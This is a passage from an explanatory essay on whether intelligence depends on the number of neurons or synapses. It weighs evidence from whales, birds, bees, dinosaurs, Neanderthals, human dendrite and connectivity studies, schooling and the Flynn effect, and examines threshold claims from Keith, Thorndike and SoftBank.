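cortical mass in primates ∝ neurons^1.087

A non-primate cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 38 times as heavy, but a primate cortex is only 12 times as heavy. Humans have a large primate brain, so they can have more cortical neurons than an elephant, whose brain is three times as heavy. Some species don't fit this pattern. A raccoon has about twice as many neurons as its brain mass would suggest, and a brown bear's cortex has only a quarter of the expected number.

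The elephant is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears. Before counting its neurons, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best guide to ability. By that measure, the elephant would have ranked above humans, with 256 billion neurons to 85 billion. Restricting the hypothesis to the cortex was reasonable, since the trunk could account for many of the extra neurons. But because the elephant result prompted this revision, it cannot also count as a successful prediction of the revised hypothesis.

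Wild birds provide better evidence. In 2022, Daniel Sol and colleagues compared neuron counts with reports of birds finding new foods or new ways to get them, as British tits did when they learned to open milk bottles. Species with more neurons innovated more. The team accounted for the resemblance between related species, which can make a few evolutionary changes look like many independent pieces of evidence. However, innovation was also linked to the number of neurons relative to body size, so the study does not show that only the absolute number matters.

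Comparisons within a species give mixed results. Guppies bred for larger brains, which also contained more neurons, did better on some tests. But laboratory mice with more neurons did not perform better than those with fewer.

### How many neurons does a whale have?

Whales could provide a decisive test of the hypothesis if researchers agreed on how many neurons whales have. Mortensen and colleagues estimated the number of neocortical neurons in ten long-finned pilot whales from the Faroe Islands using stereology, which samples thin slices of intact tissue. The whales had 37.2 billion on average, and individual estimates ranged from 29.1 to 46.3 billion. That average is nearly twice what the same Copenhagen laboratory had found in people, and there is no evidence that pilot whales are more intelligent than humans.

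Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues suspected that such counts were far too high. In the 2025 study, they dissolved half the brain of a minke whale and estimated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons. A stereological study in 2007 had found 12.8 billion in the same species. Using the team's formula for whales and their hoofed relatives, I estimate that a pilot whale with a 3.6-kilogram brain would have about 3.5 billion, less than a tenth of Mortensen and colleagues' figure.

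Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the earlier result on sparse sampling. The 2007 team counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably averaging less than one per sampling window. But sparse sampling should produce underestimates about as often as overestimates, and all ten pilot whales had high counts. The two methods also agree much better on primates than on whales, where their counts differ at least fourfold. For the rhesus macaque, Walløe and colleagues list a stereological count of 2.8 billion neurons, compared with 1.7 billion from dissolved tissue.

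The antibody that identifies neurons may work poorly on whale tissue, in which case the new method would misclassify many neurons as other cells. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their count of 133 billion other cells is close to what they expected, but 10 billion misclassified neurons would be hard to notice in such a large number. Early counts in fin whales also found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of gray matter, compared with about 2,400 in the minke whale.

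The zoologist Kai Caspar has been one of the hypothesis's main critics. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues cited the pilot whale as evidence against it in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), but after the minke whale study they withdrew this argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025). Withdrawing it was sensible given the uncertainty, but one minke whale cannot establish the neuron count for pilot whales. Until researchers use both methods on the same whale brain, whales are poor evidence for either side.

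Even an accurate count might mislead us if whale neurons serve a different function. Manger has proposed that whales evolved large brains partly to produce heat in cold water. In minke whales, all cortical neurons contain a protein associated with heat production, compared with about 35 percent in their hoofed relatives.

### Crows, parrots and giraffes

The bird equivalent of the neocortex is the pallium, a forebrain region where many neurons form clusters instead of layers. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species and found that they are packed very tightly in parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows). A raven had about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium. A blue-and-yellow macaw, whose brain weighed about 21 grams, had 1.9 billion. That is slightly more than a rhesus macaque has in its cortex, although the macaque's brain is four times as heavy.

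These results supported Herculano-Houzel's case. Scientists had long wondered how crows, with such small brains, could solve problems as well as monkeys. Part of the answer is that crows' brains contain many neurons, which can't be inferred from brain weight alone.

Neuron counts match performance less well in other comparisons. Caspar and colleagues discuss a 2017 review by Onur Güntürkün and colleagues, which compared pigeons, crows, monkeys and apes. Large monkeys and apes have two to six times as many of these neurons as crows, yet crows typically perform at a similar level. Crows have 6 to 17 times as many as pigeons, but pigeons can match both crows and primates in some tests of number and short-term memory. The tests may be too easy to separate the best performers, but if intelligence were strictly proportional to neuron count, the differences would have been hard to miss.

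Tool use follows neuron counts even less closely. Among crows, only the New Caledonian and Hawaiian species are known to make and use tools in the wild. Both live on remote islands and have unusually straight beaks, which make a stick easier to handle. Most parrots don't habitually use tools either, despite their high neuron counts. The best-known exception, the Tanimbar corella, also lives on isolated islands. A bird with plenty of neurons may never use a tool if it can get enough food with its beak.

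Caspar and colleagues also mention the giraffe, which has about 1.7 billion neurons in its forebrain. That is more than a capuchin monkey, which uses stones to crack nuts, and about as many as a macaque. The researchers doubt that giraffes think like macaques. But giraffes' intelligence has been tested very little, and the results so far are encouraging. In 2023, Alvaro Caicoya and colleagues showed four giraffes two transparent containers holding different mixtures of carrot and courgette. A researcher took a piece from each without letting the giraffes see it. The giraffes tended to choose the hand that had reached into the container with a larger share of carrots, their favourite. Until we know more about giraffes, their neuron count is a weak argument against the hypothesis.

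### What a honeybee can do with a million neurons

A honeybee has about 960,000 neurons, roughly one for every 90,000 in a human brain. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw a colour at the entrance and could find sugar only by choosing the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns they had never seen in training. Bees that had learned to match smells could also match colours. They had apparently learned something about sameness in general, not just which colour led to sugar.

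In 2009, the biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven used results like these to argue that large brains contribute less to intelligence than people assume. Models of neural circuits suggest that simple forms of counting, attention and categorization need very few neurons. In their view, intelligence depends on how the neurons are connected. Extra neurons often repeat circuits the animal already has, which may sharpen its vision or let it store more memories without giving it a new kind of ability.

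Chittka and Niven also explain why large animals might need large brains regardless of intelligence. A larger animal has to control more muscles and process information from larger sense organs. It also needs thicker nerve fibres to carry signals quickly over long distances, and these take up space.

Bees are strong evidence that some abstract learning does not require billions of neurons, but this does not show that a bee could do everything a raven can. A bee may solve a matching task with a simple memory of what it has just seen, and no one has found a bee that can plan a series of unfamiliar steps as some crows do. Defenders of the minimum claim can still hold that human intelligence needs far more neurons than a bee has.

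Some evidence from vertebrates also supports the argument about body size. Caspar and colleagues (2025) calculate that body mass accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and 90 percent among primates. They conclude that the counts partly reflect the demands of larger bodies. But a trend across such a wide range of sizes can have large exceptions. A gorilla can weigh twice as much as a person but has only about half as many cortical neurons.

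Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give another reason to doubt that big bodies need many neurons. The minke whale they studied had only 88 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, about an eighth of the human number, although the species weighs nearly seven tonnes on average. This only partly answers the critics, because the count includes the brainstem but not the cortex, and a whale has no arms or legs to control.

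### Was *Tyrannosaurus rex* as clever as a baboon?

In 2023, Herculano-Houzel applied her hypothesis to dinosaurs. She estimated a dinosaur's brain mass from the space inside its skull, then used the relationship between brain mass and neuron count in living birds to estimate how many neurons it had. She estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had 2 to 3 billion neurons in its forebrain, a number similar to a baboon's, and suggested that it might have been about as intelligent as a baboon.

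Caspar and colleagues objected to each step. Herculano-Houzel had assumed that the brain filled the whole cavity, as it does in birds, whereas they assumed that it filled 31 to 42 percent, as in crocodiles. They also thought that *Tyrannosaurus* probably packed its neurons as loosely as living reptiles do. The estimates for one skull in New York differ more than tenfold:

| Assumptions | Brain mass | Forebrain neurons |
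|---|---|---|
| Herculano-Houzel, density of a bird | 343 g | 3.3 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues, density of a bird | 118–160 g | 1.3–1.6 billion |
| Caspar and colleagues, density of a reptile | 118–160 g | 280–340 million |

Herculano-Houzel stood by her findings. In Australian Financial Review's *Like a chicken or a baboon* (2024), she says the only real disagreement is whether *Tyrannosaurus* had a brain the size of a baboon's or a smaller monkey's. She compared it with chickens and ostriches because, like them, it was a theropod and probably warm-blooded, whereas crocodiles are more distant relatives. Her reply answers the objection about brain mass better than the one about neuron density, because with a reptile's density, *Tyrannosaurus*'s neuron count would fall below the range for crows.

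Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like*, criticize both sides for oversimplifying. They think nobody can reliably estimate a dinosaur's neuron count. But according to Caspar and colleagues' reply, Jensen's team still regards the number of forebrain neurons as the best available brain measure of cognitive ability in living birds and mammals. Caspar's team accepts that the two are linked but considers the link too noisy to predict how a particular species behaves. Nobody can test the intelligence of *T. rex*, so studying it cannot settle which view is right.

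### Neanderthals and living people

Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because their brains were about as large as ours and they belonged to the same branch of primates. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread into their territory. Their skulls were longer and lower than ours, and some researchers have inferred from the shape that they were worse at planning or speaking.

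In April 2026, Tom Schoenemann and colleagues published a study in *PNAS* that compared these differences with the variation among people today. According to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, the team used brain scans to compare the average volumes of many brain regions in 100 Han Chinese people and 100 Americans of European ancestry. In nearly 70 percent of the regions, the two living groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals differed from early modern humans in earlier estimates.

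Researchers do not regard the differences between the living groups as evolutionarily significant, so Schoenemann's team argues against treating similar differences in Neanderthals as signs of inferior intelligence. This is a good argument against inferring ability from skull shape, but it does not show that Neanderthals were as intelligent as modern humans. Brain regions of the same size can differ in their neurons and connections, which fossils do not preserve.

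One of the larger differences was in anatomy linked to attention and self-control, which might mean that Neanderthals were slightly worse at both. Schoenemann thinks any disadvantage would have been very small, because brain anatomy predicts these abilities only weakly in living people. The team thinks population size, interbreeding and perhaps cultural differences are more likely to explain why the Neanderthals disappeared.

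## What besides quantity affects what a brain can do?

An extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points, although it adds few if any neurons. The structure of individual neurons and the connections between brain regions probably matter too, but the evidence is weaker. In one small group of surgical patients, those with larger and more branched neurons had higher IQs. In studies of healthy people, patterns of brain connections have usually predicted 2 to 20 percent of the variance in intelligence.

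### Dendrites, signal speed and IQ

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Researchers need tissue fresh from surgery to study them in living human cells. Surgeons treating epilepsy or a tumour deep in the temporal lobe sometimes have to remove healthy-looking cortex to reach the diseased tissue. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) used such healthy-looking cortex from 46 Dutch patients, who had taken an IQ test shortly before the operation. The team kept slices alive, recorded the electrical pulses that the neurons fired, and traced the cells' dendrites under a microscope.

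| Measure | Patients | Neurons | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of dendrites | 25 | 72 | 0.51 |
| Number of branching points | 25 | 72 | 0.46 |
| Speed of the first pulse in a series | 31 | 129 | 0.41 |
| Speed of pulses at 20 to 40 per second | 31 | 129 | 0.46 |

Speed here means how steeply the voltage rises when a pulse begins, not how fast the pulse travels. This speed falls when neurons fire repeatedly. At 20 to 40 pulses per second, it fell to 84 percent of its initial value in patients with IQs above 100, and to 74 percent in the others.

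Computer models suggest why neurons with large dendrites might also have fast pulses. A larger tree of dendrites draws off more current as a pulse begins, which makes the voltage rise faster. In the models, neurons with large trees could follow 400 to 500 input fluctuations a second, while smaller neurons could follow only about 200.

A correlation of 0.51 would be twice as strong as the one between brain volume and IQ, but the study had 25 patients, so the confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. The true correlation is probably lower, as it was for brain volume, for which Willerman's small first study also found 0.51. Miller and Sherwood (2019) point out in *What single neurons can tell us* that even with a correlation of 0.51, dendrites would account for only about a quarter of the variance in IQ.

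The patients were not typical either. Their average IQ was 90, and 41 of the 46 took epilepsy drugs, some of which can slow thinking. Goriounova's team answers that the tissue looked healthy and that neither the cell measurements nor the IQ scores varied with how long the patients had been ill. That makes disease a less likely explanation, but it does not show whether large dendrites raise IQ, because learning may also make dendrites grow. In 1993, Bob Jacobs and colleagues examined 20 brains after death and found that people with more education had longer dendrites in a language area.

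### How hard is a neuron to imitate?

A large neuron may receive more inputs and also do more with them. A unit in a typical artificial network adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule to the sum. In a real neuron, each branch can react to particular combinations of inputs before anything reaches the cell body. ELSC, a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a model in which a human neuron could produce about 25 of these local reactions independently, compared with about 14 in a rat neuron.

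David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, also at the Hebrew University, measured this complexity by training an artificial network to imitate a neuron. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), they simulated a rat neuron in detail, gave the simulation and the network the same inputs, and added layers to the network until it could predict the neuron's pulses to the millisecond. The network needed five to eight layers. They then removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapses that respond disproportionately when many nearby synapses are active at once. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

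The successful networks mostly had about 1,000 units, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), but London warned against concluding that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial unit. A later result supports his warning by showing that the size of the model needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the model's design. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with slowly fading memories, which suit the way a neuron works. This model matched the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 parameters, whereas the 2021 network needed about 10 million.

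The Hebrew University group has since used the same network to imitate every neuron and measured its errors. In the preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared simulations of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. *PNAS* published the study in July 2026. The researchers ran each simulation 12,000 times, for ten seconds each time, with random inputs adjusted so that every neuron fired about once a second. They then trained a network with three layers of 128 units on most of these runs and tested it on runs not used in training.

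Their measure of accuracy is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random moment when the neuron fired than to a random moment when it did not. They convert accuracy into complexity with this formula:

complexity = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − accuracy)) ÷ 2

An accuracy of 0.999 gives a complexity of 0, and an accuracy of 0.9 gives 1. The accuracy for one human neuron was 0.9928, so its complexity was log₁₀(7.2) ÷ 2, or about 0.43.

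The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026), the data release for the study, lists all 24 scores, which range from 0.31 to 0.43 for human neurons and from 0.19 to 0.25 for rat neurons. The averages correspond to accuracies of about 0.994 for human neurons and 0.997 for rat neurons, so the network's shortfall from perfect accuracy was about twice as large for human neurons. The averages do not mean that human neurons are 1.7 times as complex, because the scale is logarithmic and its zero is arbitrary.

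The university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (Steigman, 2026), presents the result as a challenge to the view that intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and connections. This goes further than the evidence, because the study compared simulations, which lacked some of the ion channels found in real dendrites, and did not measure any mental ability. It also compared humans only with rats. If chimpanzee neurons were as hard to imitate as human ones, neuron complexity could not explain why people are more intelligent than chimpanzees.

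### The parieto-frontal theory

Neurons can also differ in how they connect across the brain. In 2007, the psychologists Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. It attributes differences in intelligence mainly to a network linking the frontal lobes with the parietal lobes, which lie behind them near the top of the head.

According to the theory, when a woman completes a visual pattern on an IQ test, areas at the back and sides of her brain first recognize the shapes. Her parietal cortex helps her work out a rule, such as that each row gains one line. Her frontal cortex then works with the parietal cortex to test possible answers, and another frontal area helps her select one and reject the rest. White matter carries signals between these areas, so its condition should matter too.

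Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) note in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* that the original review relied on small studies with varied methods and very few scans of white matter. Later research linked intelligence to regions the theory didn't include, such as the thalamus, deep in the brain. Buchanan's team mapped white matter in 38,824 people and found connections related to general intelligence in every lobe. The theory seems to have identified important regions but left out other parts of the network.

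### Predicting intelligence from connections

Each scan yields thousands of measurements, so a model can easily fit chance patterns, and a fair test has to use people whose data were not used to build it. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier study that used maps of white matter to predict general intelligence, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.20 between predicted and actual scores. Those predictions explain 2 to 4 percent of the variance in scores, no more than brain volume alone does.

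Predictions are better when researchers use functional connectivity, which measures how closely the activity of different regions rises and falls together. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) divided 610 healthy adults into five groups, trained a model on four and predicted the general intelligence scores of the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every group's scores. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.31, which corresponds to about 10 percent of the variance. Scans taken during a language or memory task gave better predictions than scans taken during a gambling or emotion task.

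More detailed maps of the brain's connections may account for still more of the variance in intelligence. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* reports that connections between whole regions accounted for 8.1 percent on average, while patterns at individual points within the regions accounted for 19.8 percent. Another study, of 884 young adults, accounted for 20 percent, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, which reviews that result, cautions that it needs replicating.

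All these functional studies used people from the Human Connectome Project, who had similar scans and took the same tests. Predicting the scores of people from a different project is harder. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* describes predictions based on how closely brain activity follows the white matter connections. Among project members held out of the main analysis, correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25. In two smaller outside samples, they were all below 0.12 and not significant. Until the best models have passed such tests, 10 percent is a safer estimate than 20.

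Thiele and colleagues also found that they could predict intelligence about as well when they left out any one network. In most conditions, using only one network involved in attention or control worked nearly as well as using the whole brain. Different connections seem to carry much of the same information about a person's intelligence.

### The effect of a year of schooling

People who stay in school longer tend to have had higher test scores to begin with, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers would exaggerate the benefit of schooling. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people, using only studies that had dealt with this problem in one of three ways:

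| Who the studies compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling but similar earlier test scores | 1.2 |
| People who went to school before and after a change in the leaving age | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The highest figure comes from children who were still at school, and part of their gain may fade. The other studies mostly tested people later in life, so 1 or 2 points per year is a better estimate of the lasting effect. At that rate, two extra years of school raise IQ by 2 to 4 points, about as much as the sibling studies suggest for a brain one standard deviation larger.

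Schooling may improve particular skills more than general intelligence (*g*). Ritchie and colleagues found signs of this in 2015 among 1,091 Scots who had taken a test at age 11 and other tests at about 70. The distinction matters for theories of *g*, but someone who reasons better after more schooling has still gained an ability.

Practice can change the brain. Goriounova and Mansvelder (2019), in *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, describe a study in which learning to juggle temporarily changed areas that process visual motion. But schooling does not seem to leave people with larger brains. Britain raised its school leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and Nicholas Judd, Rogier Kievit and colleagues compared the brain scans of UK Biobank volunteers born just before and just after the cut-off. They found no effect of the extra year on the volume, surface area or thickness of the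 cortex. The volunteers were in late middle age or older when scanned, so any earlier change could have faded.

### Rising scores across generations

Average scores on the same IQ tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides the trend. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and 2013.

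Genes cannot explain such a rapid rise in test scores. In Norway, scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell among those born later. In 2018, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed that both trends also appeared when they compared brothers. Longer schooling, better health and more practice with abstract problems could all have contributed to the rise. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tests, since scores rose about twice as fast on unfamiliar puzzles as on tests of knowledge.

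Brains seem to have grown during the Flynn effect, so the effect doesn't prove that people can become better at reasoning while their brains stay the same size. In 2024, Charles DeCarli and colleagues published measurements of 3,226 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running health study in Massachusetts. The space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 millilitres in people born in the 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent.

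By a rough calculation, larger brains might account for about 15 percent of the rise in IQ scores. Nave and colleagues found about 2 extra IQ points for every 100 cubic centimetres of brain, so an extra 87 cubic centimetres would go with 1.7 points. At 2.8 points per decade, scores would have risen by about 11 points over the same four decades. The estimate mixes one American study with data from 31 countries, and better childhood nutrition could have raised both brain size and scores. The effect of schooling is clearer evidence that ability can improve without a larger brain.

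### Are these only better counts?

Intelligence could still depend on quantity, despite all these findings, if researchers have been counting the wrong things. Perhaps the quantity that matters is the total length of the dendrites or the number of long-distance fibres, rather than the number of neurons.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. In Aizenbud and colleagues' study, the surface area of a neuron's dendrites alone accounted for 74 percent of the variance in complexity. The simulations had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so longer dendrites received more inputs. Wiring can also be partly a matter of size. Buchanan and colleagues' estimate of the number of fibres correlated at 0.80 with brain volume. When they adjusted for the volume of each region, the estimate's average association with intelligence fell from 0.10 to 0.03.

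How synapses respond matters as well as how many there are. When Aizenbud's team gave human neurons rat-type synapses, the gap between human and rat neurons shrank but did not disappear. Total dendrite length is not clearly a better measure than neuron count. Goriounova and colleagues found longer dendrites per neuron in patients with higher IQs, while Genç and colleagues found less densely packed dendrites in people with higher scores. Both findings could be true if people with higher scores have larger neurons spaced further apart, but then higher scores would not simply go with more dendrite per volume of cortex.

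Arrangement can even matter more than the number of connections, because a network with fewer connections can have a more elaborate structure. Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, built computer models of equally wide columns of human and mouse cortex. The human column had fewer pyramidal neurons, the main type of cortical neuron, and each received fewer connections from the others (538 on average, compared with 712). Multiplying the number of neurons by the average connections per neuron gives about 5.7 million connections in the human column and 10.2 million in the mouse column. Yet the human column contained about three times as many groups in which every neuron was connected to every other, and its largest groups had 13 neurons, compared with 10 in the mouse column. Enlarging the mouse neurons did not reproduce the human pattern, which depended on dense branching near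 the cell body. The researchers chose the connections at random from the places where branches came close together, and nobody has shown that such groups make an animal more intelligent.

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can hold a network's total size fixed and measure its performance. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, compared networks that had the same number of parameters but divided them differently among their units. Networks with a moderate number of moderately complex units did better than those with many very simple units or a few very complex ones.

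Raw neural capacity leaves out how a brain is arranged and what it has learned. A list of which neurons each synapse joins and how strong each synapse is would describe both. Such a list might distinguish a woman who has learned Japanese from the same woman two years earlier, but the difference would be in the values of the entries rather than the number of them.

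## Does the variation among people refute a threshold number of synapses?

The differences among healthy people do not refute a threshold, though they are evidence that intelligence does not rise in step with the number of neurons or synapses. Everyone could be above the threshold, and comparing people would then not show where it is or whether it exists. Better evidence against a threshold comes from brains and machines that have as many parts as an adult's brain but lack an adult's abilities.

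### The argument from variation

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Healthy people differ widely in raw neural capacity.
2. Their intelligence does not differ correspondingly.
3. If raw neural capacity made a system intelligent, people who differ widely in it would differ correspondingly in intelligence.
4. Therefore, raw neural capacity does not make a system intelligent.

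The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The evidence that people differ widely in neuron count is fairly good. On the online forum LessWrong, tickybob puts the standard deviation of cortical neuron counts at 10 to 17 percent of the average, depending on the source. At 10 percent, the highest count among the middle 95 percent of people would be 1.5 times the lowest, and at 17 percent it would be twice the lowest. The evidence for synapses is much weaker, because the best count covers only five men, and the real variation among them may have been about 10 percent.

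Clark and Henneberg (2021), in *Interpopulational variation in human brain size*, make a similar argument about brain size. They cite a person of normal intelligence whose brain weighed only 850 grams, and they give 2,100 millilitres as the upper limit for humans. The largest recorded chimpanzee brain was about 500 millilitres, so a brain less than twice that size can support human thought. They conclude that brain growth alone cannot explain what is distinctive about human cognition. That conclusion is reasonable, but the 850-gram brain comes from a 1932 report, and "normal intelligence" could cover a wide range of IQs.

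Henneberg (1998) estimated that brain size explains about 1 percent of the variance in intelligence. The best current estimate is 6 percent, which is still low.

### Has anyone claimed that a count is enough?

Few serious authors have defended the threshold claim. Most of the people who seem to hold it turn out to have claimed something weaker.

Arthur Keith, a British anatomist prominent in the early twentieth century, proposed a "cerebral Rubicon". According to *Human intelligence* (2023), he thought that human intelligence became possible only when the brain reached a certain size, which he put at 600 to 750 cubic centimetres for the genus *Homo* and 900 for our own species. This size is only a minimum, so a brain could exceed it and still not be intelligent.

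The American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1927) defended a version of the proportional claim. He proposed that a person capable of advanced reasoning differs from a less able person only in being able to form more mental connections. If people were alike in other respects and grew up in identical environments, their intellect would be "closely proportional" to that number. He thought the physical basis of these connections was probably the contacts between the fibres of one neuron and the dendrites of another, which are synapses. But he denied that the number of connections was the sole cause of intellect, and listed curiosity, health and the coordination of neurons as other influences.

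Thorndike's evidence came from tests on 476 pupils and students. Some tests, such as sentence completion and arithmetic problems, required reasoning, and others, such as vocabulary, required only learned associations. Reasoning scores correlated with association scores at 0.57 on average, about as closely as the reasoning tests correlated with each other (0.53). Thorndike inferred that reasoning and association have the same cause, and that the cause is the number of connections. The correlations support a shared cause but don't identify it, because he had not counted anyone's connections.

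Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology company SoftBank, came closer to the threshold claim. In 2010, SoftBank published a 300-year plan predicting that by 2018 a chip would have more transistors than a human brain has cells, according to CNNMoney's *Softbank's 300-year plan*. SoftBank inferred from such counts that computers would certainly "far exceed the capability of human brain cells". In later slides, SoftBank (2015) put the crossing point at 30 billion transistors and gave a future artificial intelligence an IQ of 10,000. Son reached that IQ by comparing transistors with neurons, reasoning that both switch on and off, according to Futurism.

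Even Son does not seem to have expected computers to match human intelligence as soon as they reached the count. In a 2017 speech he repeated that chips would pass the brain's count in 2018 (Fortune, 2017), but he did not expect computers to exceed human intelligence for about three decades (The Japan Times, 2017). According to the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), the American futurist Ray Kurzweil also expected a gap, with computers matching the brain's computing power by about 2020 and human intelligence by about 2030.

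Critics sometimes attribute a simpler view to their opponents. Simple Heart's blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* describes an argument that AI is overtaking the brain partly because its parameters are approaching the number of human synapses. The argument also relies on how well AI performs at tasks such as software engineering.

### Comparing neurons with IQ points

The percentage difference between two people's IQs depends entirely on how psychologists chose to number the scale, so it can't meaningfully be compared with the percentage difference in their neurons. Suppose one man has twice as many cortical neurons as another, and their IQs are 110 and 100, a difference of 10 percent. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two men would score 567 and 500, a difference of 13 percent. If they had set the average at zero, the second man would score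 zero and there would be no percentage to calculate.

In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Richard Haier (2014) notes that no one has yet devised a scale of intelligence on which such percentages mean anything. Son's figure of 10,000 has the same problem, because it would be 660 standard deviations above the average on a scale that only ranks people against each other.

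Thorndike had tried to find a true zero by asking experts to judge which tasks required almost no intellect. On his scale of difficulty, the average child of six and a half reached about 30 and the average adult about 36.5, which would make the adult only 22 percent more intelligent. But Thorndike also proposed measuring intellect by the total number of tasks a person could do. If hard tasks were slightly more numerous than easy ones, as he thought, that total would grow faster each year up to the age of 16. A 16-year-old would then have at least two and a half times the intellect of a child of six and a half. So even with a true zero, the ratio between two people's intellects depends on what researchers decide to count.

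Researchers have recently tried to build such scales for AI. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* describes scales on which level 0 is a task with no demands, so a task at level 6 should be twice as demanding as one at level 3. These scales could eventually help compare machines, but they would not turn existing IQ scores into ratios.

Standard deviations allow a fairer comparison of neuron counts and IQ. *Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs* warns that converting a measure into standard deviations discards its ratios. Neuron counts therefore lose their true zero, but both measures then have the same kind of unit. In the Brazilian sample, the range within two standard deviations of the average was 6.8 to 13.6 billion cortical neurons. The same range for IQ is 70 to 130. These figures don't show that people differ less in intelligence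 than in number of neurons.

Researchers can test whether the same people are high on both measures. Nobody has done this for neuron counts, but suppose their correlation with IQ were 0.24, as it is for brain volume. Each standard deviation in neuron count would then correspond to 3.6 IQ points, and people at opposite ends of the twofold range would differ by about 14 points on average. Neuron counts would still leave most of the variation in IQ unexplained, but a difference of 14 points is not trivial.

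### A threshold of 5 billion neurons

The argument also assumes that if capacity makes a system intelligent, more capacity must make it more intelligent. If there is a threshold, capacity beyond it need not add intelligence. In Britain, learner drivers pass the theory test if they answer at least 43 of the 50 questions correctly. Learners who score 44 and 50 both pass, and comparing them would not reveal the pass mark.

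Suppose that any brain with at least 5 billion neocortical neurons is intelligent. The counts in the Danish research ran from 14.7 to 32.0 billion, so everyone in that range would be far above the threshold and, as the claim predicts, intelligent. Differences in their test scores could come from schooling, health or the arrangement of their neurons, and would not be evidence for or against the threshold.

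The same is true of synapses. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, 5 billion neurons would have 35 trillion. The five men in the best synapse count averaged 164 trillion. Even if all the variation in that study were real, a man two standard deviations below the average would have about 108 trillion, three times the threshold.

Extra capacity above the threshold could also help, but by less and less. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, the biologist Lars Chittka compares larger brains in many animals to bigger hard drives rather than better processors. Artificial networks also tend to improve by smaller amounts as they grow.

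For example, suppose every doubling of cortical neurons brought the same increase in ability. A rhesus macaque has about 1.7 billion cortical neurons and a human about 16 billion, a gap of just over three doublings. The range among healthy people is only about one doubling. The number of neurons could then explain much of the difference between humans and macaques but much less of the difference between two people. IQ scores cannot show whether returns diminish this way, because equal gaps in scores may not be equal gaps in ability. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that the scores can at best rank people.

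### What the variation does count against

Thorndike made one prediction that does not need a true zero. If people were alike in other respects, ranking them by test score should give the same order as ranking them by their number of connections. Ranking them by brain volume does not give nearly the same order. Of two women whose brains differ by one standard deviation, the one with the larger brain would score higher only about 57 percent of the time. This does not refute Thorndike's exact hypothesis, because volume is an imperfect guide to the number of synapses and people differ in other respects. But such a weak relationship makes it very unlikely that quantity alone determines a person's intelligence.

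The variation also counts against any precise threshold for intelligence. A threshold of 86 billion neurons would exclude all five of the healthy older women in the 2013 study, who averaged 67 billion. If 86 billion were enough but not necessary, that would be consistent with the women's abilities, but the number would no longer mark the point at which a brain becomes intelligent.

Keith's limit of 900 cubic centimetres for modern humans has a similar problem. The 850-gram brain that Clark and Henneberg cite would have occupied about 820 cubic centimetres, but a skull also holds fluid and membranes, so the skull's capacity may have been close to Keith's limit. The lower limit for the genus *Homo* looks wrong too. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres and apparently made stone tools.

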